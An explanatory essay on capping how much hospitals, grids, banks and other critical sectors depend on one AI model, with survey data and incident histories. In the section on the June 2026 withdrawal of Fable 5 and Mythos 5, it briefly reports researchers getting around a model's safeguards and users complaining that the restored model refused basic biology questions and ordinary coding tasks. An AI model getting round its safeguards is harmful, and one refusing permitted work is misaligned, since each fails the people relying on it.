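# Limits on how much critical infrastructure may depend on one AI system

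## What does it mean for critical sectors to depend on one AI system?

Critical sectors depend on one AI system when hospitals, electricity grids, banks and other essential services run important work on the same model, so that a single failure can interrupt many of them at once. This dependence can be hard to notice. Suppose three hospitals buy a program that drafts discharge papers and checks them against each patient's prescriptions. The grid operator in the same region buys a planning tool that schedules power line repairs. A local bank's engineers write their own agent, meaning software that carries out a task in several steps with little human direction, and let it hold or release suspicious payments. These products come from different companies, but each sends its text over the internet to the same language model. If the model's developer withdraws it one morning, then on the same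 day patients wait for their discharge papers, repair crews have no schedule and held payments pile up.

In this debate, an AI system is a model, or an agent that runs on one, that an operator uses in its work. The provider is the company that develops the model or sells access to it. One proposed response to the danger is a concentration limit, or cap, which sets the largest share of an activity that may depend on one supplier or system. Judging such a limit requires knowing exactly what the operators share and what would stop if they lost it.

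### Which services count as critical

European Union law defines critical infrastructure by the services that depend on it. The directive on the resilience of critical entities calls a service essential if it is "crucial for the maintenance of vital societal functions", economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. Critical infrastructure is any asset, network or system, or part of one, that is needed to provide such a service. This definition seems broad enough to cover an AI model that a hospital could not run without.

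The American statute, which dates from 2001 and is still in force, covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The federal government recognises 16 critical sectors, and AI is not one of them. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges the president to add it. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the most advanced models to get this status eventually, in either a new sector or an existing one, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). Britain's list of critical national infrastructure includes energy, health, transport and water, and the government added data centres in 2024, according to Pinsent Masons' *Value of data centres to UK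 economy highlighted by government action*. American data centres have no equivalent status, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Official lists of critical infrastructure can serve two different aims. In the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Brian Humphreys distinguishes protecting particular assets from keeping whole functions going, which involves trying to make any single component less critical. Designating AI as a sector would mostly help protect models and data centres. A cap would leave them as exposed as before but reduce how much stops when one fails. The relevant unit for a cap is therefore the critical function, an activity whose interruption would seriously harm the public, such as clearing payments or controlling a grid.

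### The layers at which operators can share a dependence

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI industry as a network of organisations. A company is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and the company that receives it is downstream. Dependence can occur at several layers of this network, and the layers fail in different ways.

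Chips are the furthest upstream in the supply chain. A shortage would delay new data centres long before it stopped the ones already running, so chip problems mostly take effect slowly. Cloud companies rent out the computers that run models, and an outage at one of them stops whatever it hosts. The model provider is next in the chain, and if it goes bankrupt or a government orders it to stop, customers may lose every model it sells.

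A provider usually sells more than one family of closely related models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, counts this as a partial protection because a provider's families tend to fail in different ways. Providers release each family in successive versions and retire old ones. The same paper lists a version's retirement or abrupt withdrawal as a separate exposure, because it can change the risks of many businesses at once even though nothing has malfunctioned.

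The product, such as the hospitals' discharge software, is nearest to the user. Some products only answer questions, while others contain an agent that can release a payment or change a schedule. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that such an agent's mistakes can spread at machine speed before anyone steps in.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats each layer as a separate market with its own degree of concentration, so we can infer little about how many firms sell models from the fact that few make a certain chip. Two operators may likewise rely on the same suppliers at one layer and entirely different ones at another. The table, which uses invented names, extends the opening illustration to a telephone company and a tax office.

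| Layer | Hospitals | Grid operator | Bank | Telephone company | Tax office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product or agent | Discharge software | Repair planner | Payments agent | Fault-report sorter | Letter sorter |
| Model version | Alder 4 | Alder 4 | Alder 4 | Alder 3 | Birch 2 |
| Model family | Alder | Alder | Alder | Alder | Birch |
| Provider | Firm P | Firm P | Firm P | Firm P | Firm Q |
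| Cloud | North | South | South | South | North |
| Chip designer | Firm Z | Firm Z | Firm Z | Firm Z | Firm Z |

If Firm P withdraws Alder 4, the hospitals, the grid operator and the bank lose their tools, but the telephone company can keep using the older version. If a court orders Firm P to close, the telephone company loses its tools too. If the North cloud has an outage, the hospitals and the tax office lose their tools at the same time, although they use different models from different providers, while the grid operator can keep using Alder 4. Saying that two operators "use the same AI" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether they share a model version, a provider or a cloud.

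It is harder to identify the AI system an operator depends on when the operator uses it through another supplier's product. Cen and colleagues collected public documents about such links. One describes ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reaching OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud business. Another describes IBM renting models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. A hospital that bought such an application from IBM would depend on OpenAI without a contract with it. The supplier in the middle would not know everything that matters either. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that application developers send inputs to a model and get outputs back without necessarily seeing how it works inside. Shelby observes that AI also often enters a firm inside a purchased product, or through a team that adds it to a workflow,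 and that nobody then records it in the firm's register of dependencies.

### One operator, one sector, several sectors

Market concentration describes how far a few suppliers account for a market's sales or usage. Critical sectors can depend on one AI system without a concentrated market, and a market can be concentrated without creating that dependence. If ten providers each had a tenth of a country's market for AI models, its hospitals would still depend on a single system if they all bought software from the same medical supplier and that supplier used one of the ten. If instead one provider had 70 percent of all sales, nearly all of them to advertising agencies and students, its collapse would be a nuisance to those customers but would not affect the power grid.

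The rules on critical entities in the European Union already keep these things apart. When a government there judges how disruptive the failure of an essential service would be, it must consider the operator's market share, the extent to which other sectors depend on the service, and whether there are alternative ways to supply it, each as a separate criterion. The Financial Stability Board, or FSB, an international body that monitors the financial system, draws similar lines for AI services that banks and insurers buy from outside. It suggests that authorities track how much financial firms use such services, how critical the services are, how many critical ones rest on a single provider or on closely connected ones, and how easily firms could replace them. (How to turn such indicators into a measure is a subject of its own.)

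A single operator can become dependent on one provider without making any one risky choice. Shelby gives the example of a financial firm that uses the same outside provider for its customer-service assistant, for several office tools and for analysing new clients' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical, but the firm would lose all of them at once if the provider failed, and it sees this only if it counts its uses by provider. Measuring dependence across a sector requires the same count for many firms, and no firm has the figures for the others.

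When one bank's systems fail, customers can pay with a card from another bank, and when one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can go to the next hospital. Dependence within a sector matters because these alternatives are lost if the other bank or hospital runs on the same AI system that failed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two further problems that arise when several sectors depend on one system. A shared weakness may cause several services to fail under similar conditions, which engineers call common-mode failure. Failure may also propagate, when trouble in one service brings down another. In the opening illustration, the hospitals and the grid operator lose their tools together because they share a model, which is a common-mode failure. If the late repairs then cause a power cut at a hospital, the failure has propagated. The two can occur together, but simultaneous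 failures do not by themselves prove that one caused the other.

Both mechanisms weaken plans that look sound from inside one sector. A hospital may plan to fall back on the telephone, then discover during the failure that the telephone company runs on the same model. Limits set sector by sector can also miss this shared dependence. Suppose banking, electricity and hospitals each obey a cap of 40 percent, but all three place their 40 percent with the same system. One failure would still hit all three sectors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that when a model serves many sectors, its developer and regulators struggle to track everything it supports.

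### What would actually stop

Gross dependence is the share of a critical activity that uses a given AI system. Net dependence is the share that would stop if the system failed and only tested fallbacks were available. For example, if a region's hospitals discharge 1,000 patients a day and use software that runs on one model for 600 of them, gross dependence is 60 percent. If a drill has shown that ward staff can handle 450 of those 600 on paper, net dependence is 15 percent. If the hospitals have a written paper procedure but have never tested it, net dependence should count as 60 percent.

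A fallback is another AI system, simpler software or a manual procedure that keeps the function going. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if a firm has documented it but not staffed or rehearsed it. He describes a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions while a contact centre stands by with enough staff to take over the full volume. This firm has a real fallback, though it will be tempted to save money by shrinking the contact centre. Another firm replaces the fixed rules that used to screen its payments with a machine-learning model and then dismantles the old software, so it has nothing to return to.

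Substitutability is how quickly and how fully another system could take over the same work. Shelby sorts AI components into three classes. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced or non-AI form, and irreducible if the service would fail without it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to measure how fully one model could replace another. For each model in use, a bank finds the next-best model from a different provider on the skill the task needs, then compares their Elo ratings, a scale from chess that ranks players by their results against one another. The bank would lose much less performance by switching across a gap of 2 points than a gap of 10. The ratings don't measure how quickly the bank could switch, and any switch would still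 need its own security, legal and risk review.

Switching speed matters because each function has a tolerable outage, the longest interruption it can undergo before serious harm. British financial rules have a close equivalent, the impact tolerance. *Impact tolerances*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, defines it as the "maximum tolerable level of disruption" to an important business service, measured in time and by any other relevant metric. Suppose that switching to another model takes two days. A grid operator that plans its repairs a week ahead might hardly suffer, while a bank that must release payments within hours would be in serious trouble. Fallbacks have time limits too. Nurses who can manage on paper for a weekend may not manage for two months, and a withdrawn model may never come back. The same operator can therefore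 have low net dependence for a short outage and high net dependence for a long one.

Time alone does not capture every failure, however. An AI system can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse, for example because the provider has changed the underlying model. Shelby argues that firms should therefore set a tolerance for wrong answers as well as missing ones, and decide beforehand when to treat a degraded system as failed. This seems right, and it widens the meaning of "stop", because a bank that can no longer trust its payments agent has to switch it off even though the agent is still running.

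### What a cap would do

A cap sets a maximum share. For example, it might allow no more than 40 percent (an illustrative figure) of a country's card payments to pass through fraud checks that run on one provider's models. Banks could still use that provider, but they could not all use it for every payment.

A ban is blunter than a cap because it would keep the system out of the function entirely. Supervising the supplier doesn't limit its share. In finance, the EU and the UK can each designate a critical third party, a supplier so important that regulators oversee it directly. They can press it to test its systems and report incidents, but every bank in the country may still buy from it. Supervision aims to make failures rarer, whereas a cap limits how much a single failure can affect. Requiring each operator to hold a backup doesn't limit the provider's share either. It can help a great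 deal, but if all the operators choose the same second model, they all depend on that one too.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for both supervision and a cap on dependence where many financial institutions' agents call one provider's AI model. It reasons that no institution can provide the protection alone because the harm arises at the model they share. The argument relies on a mathematical model with illustrative parameters, and it does not establish what the cap should be.

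The effect of a cap also depends on how the rule defines the share. Under a cap on net dependence, an operator could comply by building and testing a fallback, so the rule would be close to a backup requirement with a sector-wide target. Under a cap on gross dependence, only moving work to another system would count, so a hospital with an excellent paper procedure might still have to switch. The layer the cap applies to matters just as much. Operators could satisfy a cap on model versions by dividing their use between Alder 3 and Alder 4, but they would lose both if Firm P went bankrupt.

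## How much do critical sectors rely on a few AI systems today?

Outside companies supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that British financial firms rated as most important in 2026, up from 35 percent in 2024. The rise suggests that banks and insurers increasingly depend on AI they do not control. The 53 percent combines all outside suppliers, so it doesn't show how much these firms depend on the same AI. It also doesn't show what would stop working if one supplier failed. Finance is a good place to start because its regulators ask firms about AI in some detail, but its figures can't be applied to hospitals or power grids.

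### British financial firms

The 53 percent comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave towards customers and markets. They published it on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The firms reported on themselves, and each decided which of its systems were of high materiality, roughly the ones that matter most to its business. The table compares the results with those of 2024, when 118 firms responded. The figures come from DIGIT and from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

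| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems that firms rated high-materiality | 16% | about 7% |
| High-materiality systems that come from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |

The regulators caution that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparison of the two surveys. Wraight notes that the number of high-materiality systems rose even though their share fell. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, and the number of high-materiality systems from outside suppliers must have grown by more than half. But the number of firms responding grew by two thirds, so a typical firm does not necessarily have more of these systems than before.

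A few heavy users also strongly affect the averages. The ten firms with the most AI systems reported 43 percent of the total, while almost half of all firms reported ten or fewer systems each. If those ten firms buy unusually many systems from outside, they raise the sector's figure substantially. A regulator judging the danger to the public would need to know how much of the country's payments or lending those ten firms handle, which a count of systems doesn't show.

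The survey's concentration figure covers suppliers of cloud and computing power rather than AI models. The three largest accounted for 79 percent of the relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT. If each relationship counts once, a trial project adds as much to that total as a bank's main payment system. The combined share is also a poor guide to the largest supplier's share, which could be anywhere from about 26 percent to more than 70 percent.

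The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three model providers accounted for 44 percent of those that firms named, compared with 73 percent for cloud and 33 percent for data. Two years ago, then, British finance was less concentrated among a few model providers than among a few cloud providers. The model figure is too old to describe the market now, and even a current one wouldn't be enough to show how much firms depend on one provider's model, since they may use it through several suppliers.

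The technology industry's answer to such figures is wider choice. Its British trade association, techUK, argues in *AI and the Sovereignty Dividend* (25 November 2026) that financial firms "don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", referring to the layers of computers and software beneath a service. It says that capability, control and choice matter instead. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) lists some of the accompanying recommendations. Contracts should cover the possible withdrawal of a model, and buyers should stop duplicating one another's supplier checks, which would help smaller developers compete. More flexible designs would let a bank consider another provider without replacing a whole system.

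These measures would make each firm's AI easier to replace, and the clause on withdrawal seems particularly useful, but they would not stop most firms from choosing the same supplier. Because techUK represents technology companies, it has a commercial interest in a remedy that does not restrict their sales.

### What the systems do

A bank can use AI widely without relying on it for anything urgent. Among the firms that completed the full British survey, 80 percent had agents in live use and another 14 percent planned to introduce them within a year. Most of the agents' work is fairly modest. All the firms with agents in live use had them support human decisions, 46 percent of firms had agents that act within preset rules, and 22 percent had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent had agents that start and finish tasks with little human involvement. The most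 common uses were office productivity and programming.

About 16 percent of firms had agents that communicate with customers automatically, and 34 percent either had them or planned to. For executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, the share that had agents or planned them for the coming year was at most 9 percent. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on a report in the *Financial Times*.

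Limited autonomy makes it less likely that payments would stop the moment an agent failed, but it does not show that finance could carry on without AI. A bank can still depend on an agent that only gives advice if it no longer employs enough people to do the analysis without it. Software that is not an agent can also hold up payments. For example, the failure of a fraud detector that only scores transactions can do so if the bank releases nothing without a score. The survey's answers on autonomy therefore help in assessing how an AI system might cause harm by acting badly, but the effects of losing the system would depend more on staffing and fallbacks.

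### Euro area banks and the argument about shared risk

Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks (broadly the largest) use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in the same week that most current uses involve limited autonomy, though agents are starting to get more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. Like the British 86 percent, the euro area figure measures only whether a bank uses the technology, so a bank whose staff summarise documents with a chatbot counts the same as one that screens every loan with a model.

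Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems* summarises a speech in which Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, said that banks mostly develop their proprietary AI tools in-house and turn to specialised suppliers for cybersecurity and regulatory reporting. This suggests that banks are more self-reliant than the British results do, but the two accounts may be compatible, because a tool written by a bank's own engineers can run on a rented model, like the payments agent in the opening illustration. Banks in smaller countries may have less choice. A contributor to Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) expects many Czech institutions to rely on shared platforms because their market is small.

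*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026), which the ECB published on 18 November 2026, draws on recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new research. Its central argument, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), is that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

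Limits set sector by sector can miss a dependence that several sectors share, and supervisors can miss one within finance if they look at one activity at a time. A supervisor who examined only lending might see one bank using one supplier and not be concerned, even though an insurer sorts claims with the same model and an asset manager uses it to research companies. Differences between tasks protect the system only if the tasks depend on different suppliers.

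According to EconoTimes, the ECB paper finds that financial firms are also exposed to AI through other companies, including those whose businesses AI is changing. The ECB researchers' indicator shows that a sizeable share of companies, mainly in information technology and finance, are exposed to AI's opportunities and risks. A bank with a good fallback for its own AI systems could therefore still lose money if its borrowers had none.

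The argument explains persuasively how trouble could spread, but the data that EconoTimes describes do not establish its extent. They measure adoption, automation and companies' exposure to AI in general, but not how many banks share a provider. The paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. Supervisors had only recently begun gathering some of that information. In February, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the ECB was holding workshops to find out how banks use generative AI.

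### Why usage and revenue are poor substitutes

Providers know a good deal about how customers use their models, and some publish part of it. The ECB paper cites an index from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On Claude.ai, the company's chat service, people handed over whole tasks in 39 percent of task-oriented interactions in August 2025, up from 27 percent in January, and used Claude as an assistant in the rest. This is good evidence that people delegate more than they did, but it covers only one provider's chat service, and the delegated tasks may be trivial, such as tidying a spreadsheet.

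Revenue has the opposite weakness, since it covers everything a company sells but doesn't show how customers use it. Amazon's cloud sales grew 39 percent to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes. A hospital storing records and a shop running holiday advertising both count toward that total in proportion to what they pay.

A provider's share of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, can be a poor guide to how much harm its failure would do, although it seems closer to real use than some other measures. The work that consumes the most tokens is seldom the most urgent. An agent may use millions of tokens to write a computer program, while a check on a card payment can end in a single word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one provider processes 60 percent of a country's tokens, nearly all for programmers, and another processes 2 percent, including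 the fraud checks on half of all card payments. The second provider's failure would do far more immediate harm, even though it would rank near the bottom by tokens.

Resale distorts these shares further. When a company uses a model through a cloud supplier, as ByteDance used OpenAI's, the supplier collects the payment, and outsiders may credit the use to the wrong firm. An operator that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines may pay the developer nothing and appear in no provider's usage figures. A regulator could therefore use shares of revenue or tokens to help decide which companies to ask about, but not to measure dependence.

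### Hospitals, grids and other sectors outside finance

Across the wider economy, about 20 percent of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, according to figures the ECB paper cites from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. That was about 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024, and use was higher in northern Europe than in the south and east. In American surveys, use is higher in information technology and communications, finance and professional services than in manufacturing. The paper warns that such surveys are not directly comparable, because they define AI differently, question different groups and word their questions differently. These differences account for part of the gap between 20 percent of EU enterprises and nearly nine in ten large banks, though a gap that wide probably reflects a real difference too.

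In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) uses a survey and in-depth interviews to examine how many businesses use AI, how often, in which areas of their work and with what share of their staff. This information helps track the spread of AI, but setting a cap would require more detail. If 60 percent of water companies (an invented figure) said they used AI every day, they might be using it to draft replies to complaints or to decide when to run the pumps. They might all use one provider or ten, and they might have a tested manual procedure to replace every use or none.

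ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić writes in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" increases operational risk for public authorities as well as private firms. This is his judgement, and he does not estimate how many agencies would lose a service if a provider failed.

None of the adoption figures here measures net dependence in energy, health, telecoms, transport, water or government. They therefore cannot show whether a country's hospitals are safe, or whether the withdrawal of one AI system would cause a blackout. Dependence could also differ greatly between hospitals and grid operators, because they buy different software and have different manual procedures to return to.

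### Why surveys miss indirect dependence

Even in finance, firms often know little about the AI they buy. In the 2026 British survey, 77 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they had developed themselves, but only 24 percent said the same of systems from outside suppliers, according to Wraight. For outside systems, 81 percent relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts, and a third of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on adoption. Forty percent rated dependence on critical outside suppliers a high or severe concern now, and 63 percent expected it to be one within three years. These ratings are opinions, and most of the firms surveyed did not report deep knowledge of the systems they buy.

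Critical sectors' reliance on particular AI models is hard to trace, partly because software companies may have commercial reasons not to disclose whose model they use. They can also change models without changing the product's name. A bank that is asked for its suppliers will then accurately list software companies, but not the models behind their products. EU law requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, which may help, but firms can enter only the links they know about. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes model providers as having trouble tracking how their models are used, so they cannot easily fill the gap either.

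Official bodies have recognised the lack of information for some time. In November 2024 the FSB wrote of "limited data on AI usage", according to Global Relay's *FSB report highlights need to minimise AI risk to financial stability*. A year later the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), which watches for risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, ranked the features of AI that could worsen those risks. It put the difficulty of monitoring AI first, ahead of the concentration of providers and the uniformity of models. That order seems sensible, because the error from missing information can be very large. Suppose ten banks of equal size each buy fraud-detection software from a different company, and eight of those companies run it on the same model. A survey of direct suppliers would show ten companies with a tenth of the market each, but losing that one model would disable the software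 at eight of the ten banks.

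## What has happened when a widely used system failed or was withdrawn?

Past failures and withdrawals are some of the best evidence of what would stop if a widely used AI system failed, because surveys of AI use show little about this. Some of these events cut off the service, which people notice within minutes. In others, the system keeps running but gives wrong answers or takes wrong actions. This can go on for days without triggering a fallback that starts only when answers stop arriving.

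| Failure | What users are left with |
|---|---|
| Outage | No service, usually for hours |
| Faulty update | No service if the update crashes something, a wrong service if it only makes the answers worse |
| Security flaw | A service that still works but that attackers can misuse |
| Legal or political withdrawal | No service, often for an unpredictable time |
| Provider insolvency | A service that may run for a while without repairs, then stops |
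| Wrong actions by agents | A service that seems normal while it does damage |

An operator that finds a security flaw or a misbehaving agent can switch the system off, but the harm done before then can be large. In a hypothetical case, an agent handles 5,000 payments an hour and wrongly releases one in a hundred. If a clerk notices after eight hours, 400 bad payments have gone out. If 20 banks of the same size use the agent, the total is 8,000.

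The effect of a withdrawal also depends on where the model runs. Most operators use a model over the internet and lose it as soon as the provider turns it off. An operator that has downloaded an open model can keep running it after the developer goes bankrupt, though perhaps nobody will fix its flaws.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-known case of one supplier's fault disrupting several sectors did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that many large organisations run on their Windows computers to detect attacks. Falcon works deep inside the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already installed it kept crashing on restart, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

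Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update hit 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and emergency call centres in several American states had system problems. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. CrowdStrike said that 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, six days after the fault, and about 99 percent by 29 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its American rivals returned to normal much sooner.

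The CrowdStrike outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. A cap on CrowdStrike's share of Windows computers would have had no effect, because the company was far below any plausible limit. The damage was widespread because its customers included many airlines, hospitals and banks.

A second supplier would have helped only organisations that had already split their computers between two security products, because nobody could install a replacement on a machine that would not start. Sending the update to a few customers first would probably have prevented most of the harm at much lower cost, and CrowdStrike adopted staged releases afterwards.

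An AI model that customers reach over the internet should be easier to restore than the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, because the provider can repair it centrally and the customers' computers keep working. The outage is therefore better evidence of how far one supplier's fault can spread than of how long an AI failure would last.

### An AI provider's outage, June 2025

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and the interface that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models partly failed for more than ten hours. Some requests failed or took much longer than usual. OpenAI traced the fault to a routine operating-system update that cut many of its servers off from the network.

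A company whose software could send the same request to another provider could have kept working, though perhaps with somewhat different answers. But switching does not always work. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach for several hours, so anyone who used one as a backup for the other was likely to lose both.

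A ten-hour outage could be longer than some critical functions can tolerate. But OpenAI's explanation covered only the cause of the fault, not its customers' losses, so it is hard to tell whether the outage interrupted any critical function.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

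The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards and is meant for general use. Security researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method uncovered only minor software flaws that were already public and that other companies' models could also find.

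The government did not publish its order. The most likely legal basis is a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips to China, but none as broad as this order. Without public criteria, operators cannot judge how likely another withdrawal is or which model it would affect.

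Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but disabled it only days after its release. Very few organisations can have rebuilt a critical function around it by then, and most of its users had presumably relied on an older model the week before. Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest of Anthropic's range kept running, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Many customers could probably return to one of those models by changing a setting, though they would have lost whatever Fable 5 did better.

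Users of Mythos 5 had no such easy substitute. Earlier in June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that many companies with access were using it to find weaknesses in software and test their defences. Two days after the withdrawal, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the administration to reverse it, complaining in a letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The harm was mostly delay. A flaw that a security team would have found in June might stay open for another few weeks, which matters a great deal, but only if an attacker finds it in that time.

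Anthropic restored access in stages. On 26 June it restored Mythos for a set of American organisations, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that they included over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July, about 19 days after it disappeared. Customers using it through the large cloud companies waited a little longer. Mythos remained limited to American organisations that the government had approved, so any foreign organisation that had used it before still had no access.

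Anthropic had also added safeguards by the time Fable returned, and within days some users complained that it now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. An operator that had tested Fable in early June would have needed to test it again in July.

The order removed two model versions but left Anthropic in business, and an older Anthropic model helped with ordinary work. A second supplier would have helped too. A cap on dependence on any single model version would have addressed this event directly. Capping dependence on Anthropic as a whole would have addressed a larger loss, which did not happen.

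A second American supplier offers less protection when access is restricted for political reasons. On 26 June OpenAI said it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers, as the administration had requested. No OpenAI customer lost a model it already had, but the same government had limited access to the newest models of two competing providers within a month. A French hospital that wanted to protect itself against that risk would need a provider outside American jurisdiction or an open model on its own machines.

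### The Pentagon's order to stop using Claude

The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Anthropic's Claude and had not quite finished by the deadline. The order to stop using Claude came from the customer and covered all of Anthropic's products. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products "as soon as practical"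 and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth at first said military contractors could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal notice was narrower. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the notice applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on other projects.

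#### Why replacement was slow

The military had few alternatives because it keeps secret information on separate, classified networks, where a model can run only after passing strict security reviews. Until shortly before the order, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system able to work in the Pentagon's classified cloud, as Tiron reported in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

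Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude on military networks depended on whether people counted only the model swap or also the work around it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that a source close to Palantir, the company that hosts Claude on those networks, called it "simple" to swap one model for another. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, pointed out that technicians must also disconnect each piece of software that uses the model, and that the replacement needs its own approvals. She said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months at the Pentagon.

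Lauren Kahn also expected staff habits to cause trouble. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers need a second look. With a new model, they may keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the different ones its successor makes. Replacing a system can therefore restore the service but introduce errors that staff miss, at least for a while. A plan that counts only the hours until the new model starts would overlook this.

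#### What had moved by autumn

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks within hours of Hegseth's declaration, but the deal did not immediately provide a working replacement. In early March the military was still using Claude in its operations against Iran, according to Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. Some units moved quickly. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for command and targeting, according to Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In early June, more than three months after the OpenAI deal, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

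The 180 days ended on 2 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of classified AI workloads had moved off Anthropic. He said the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

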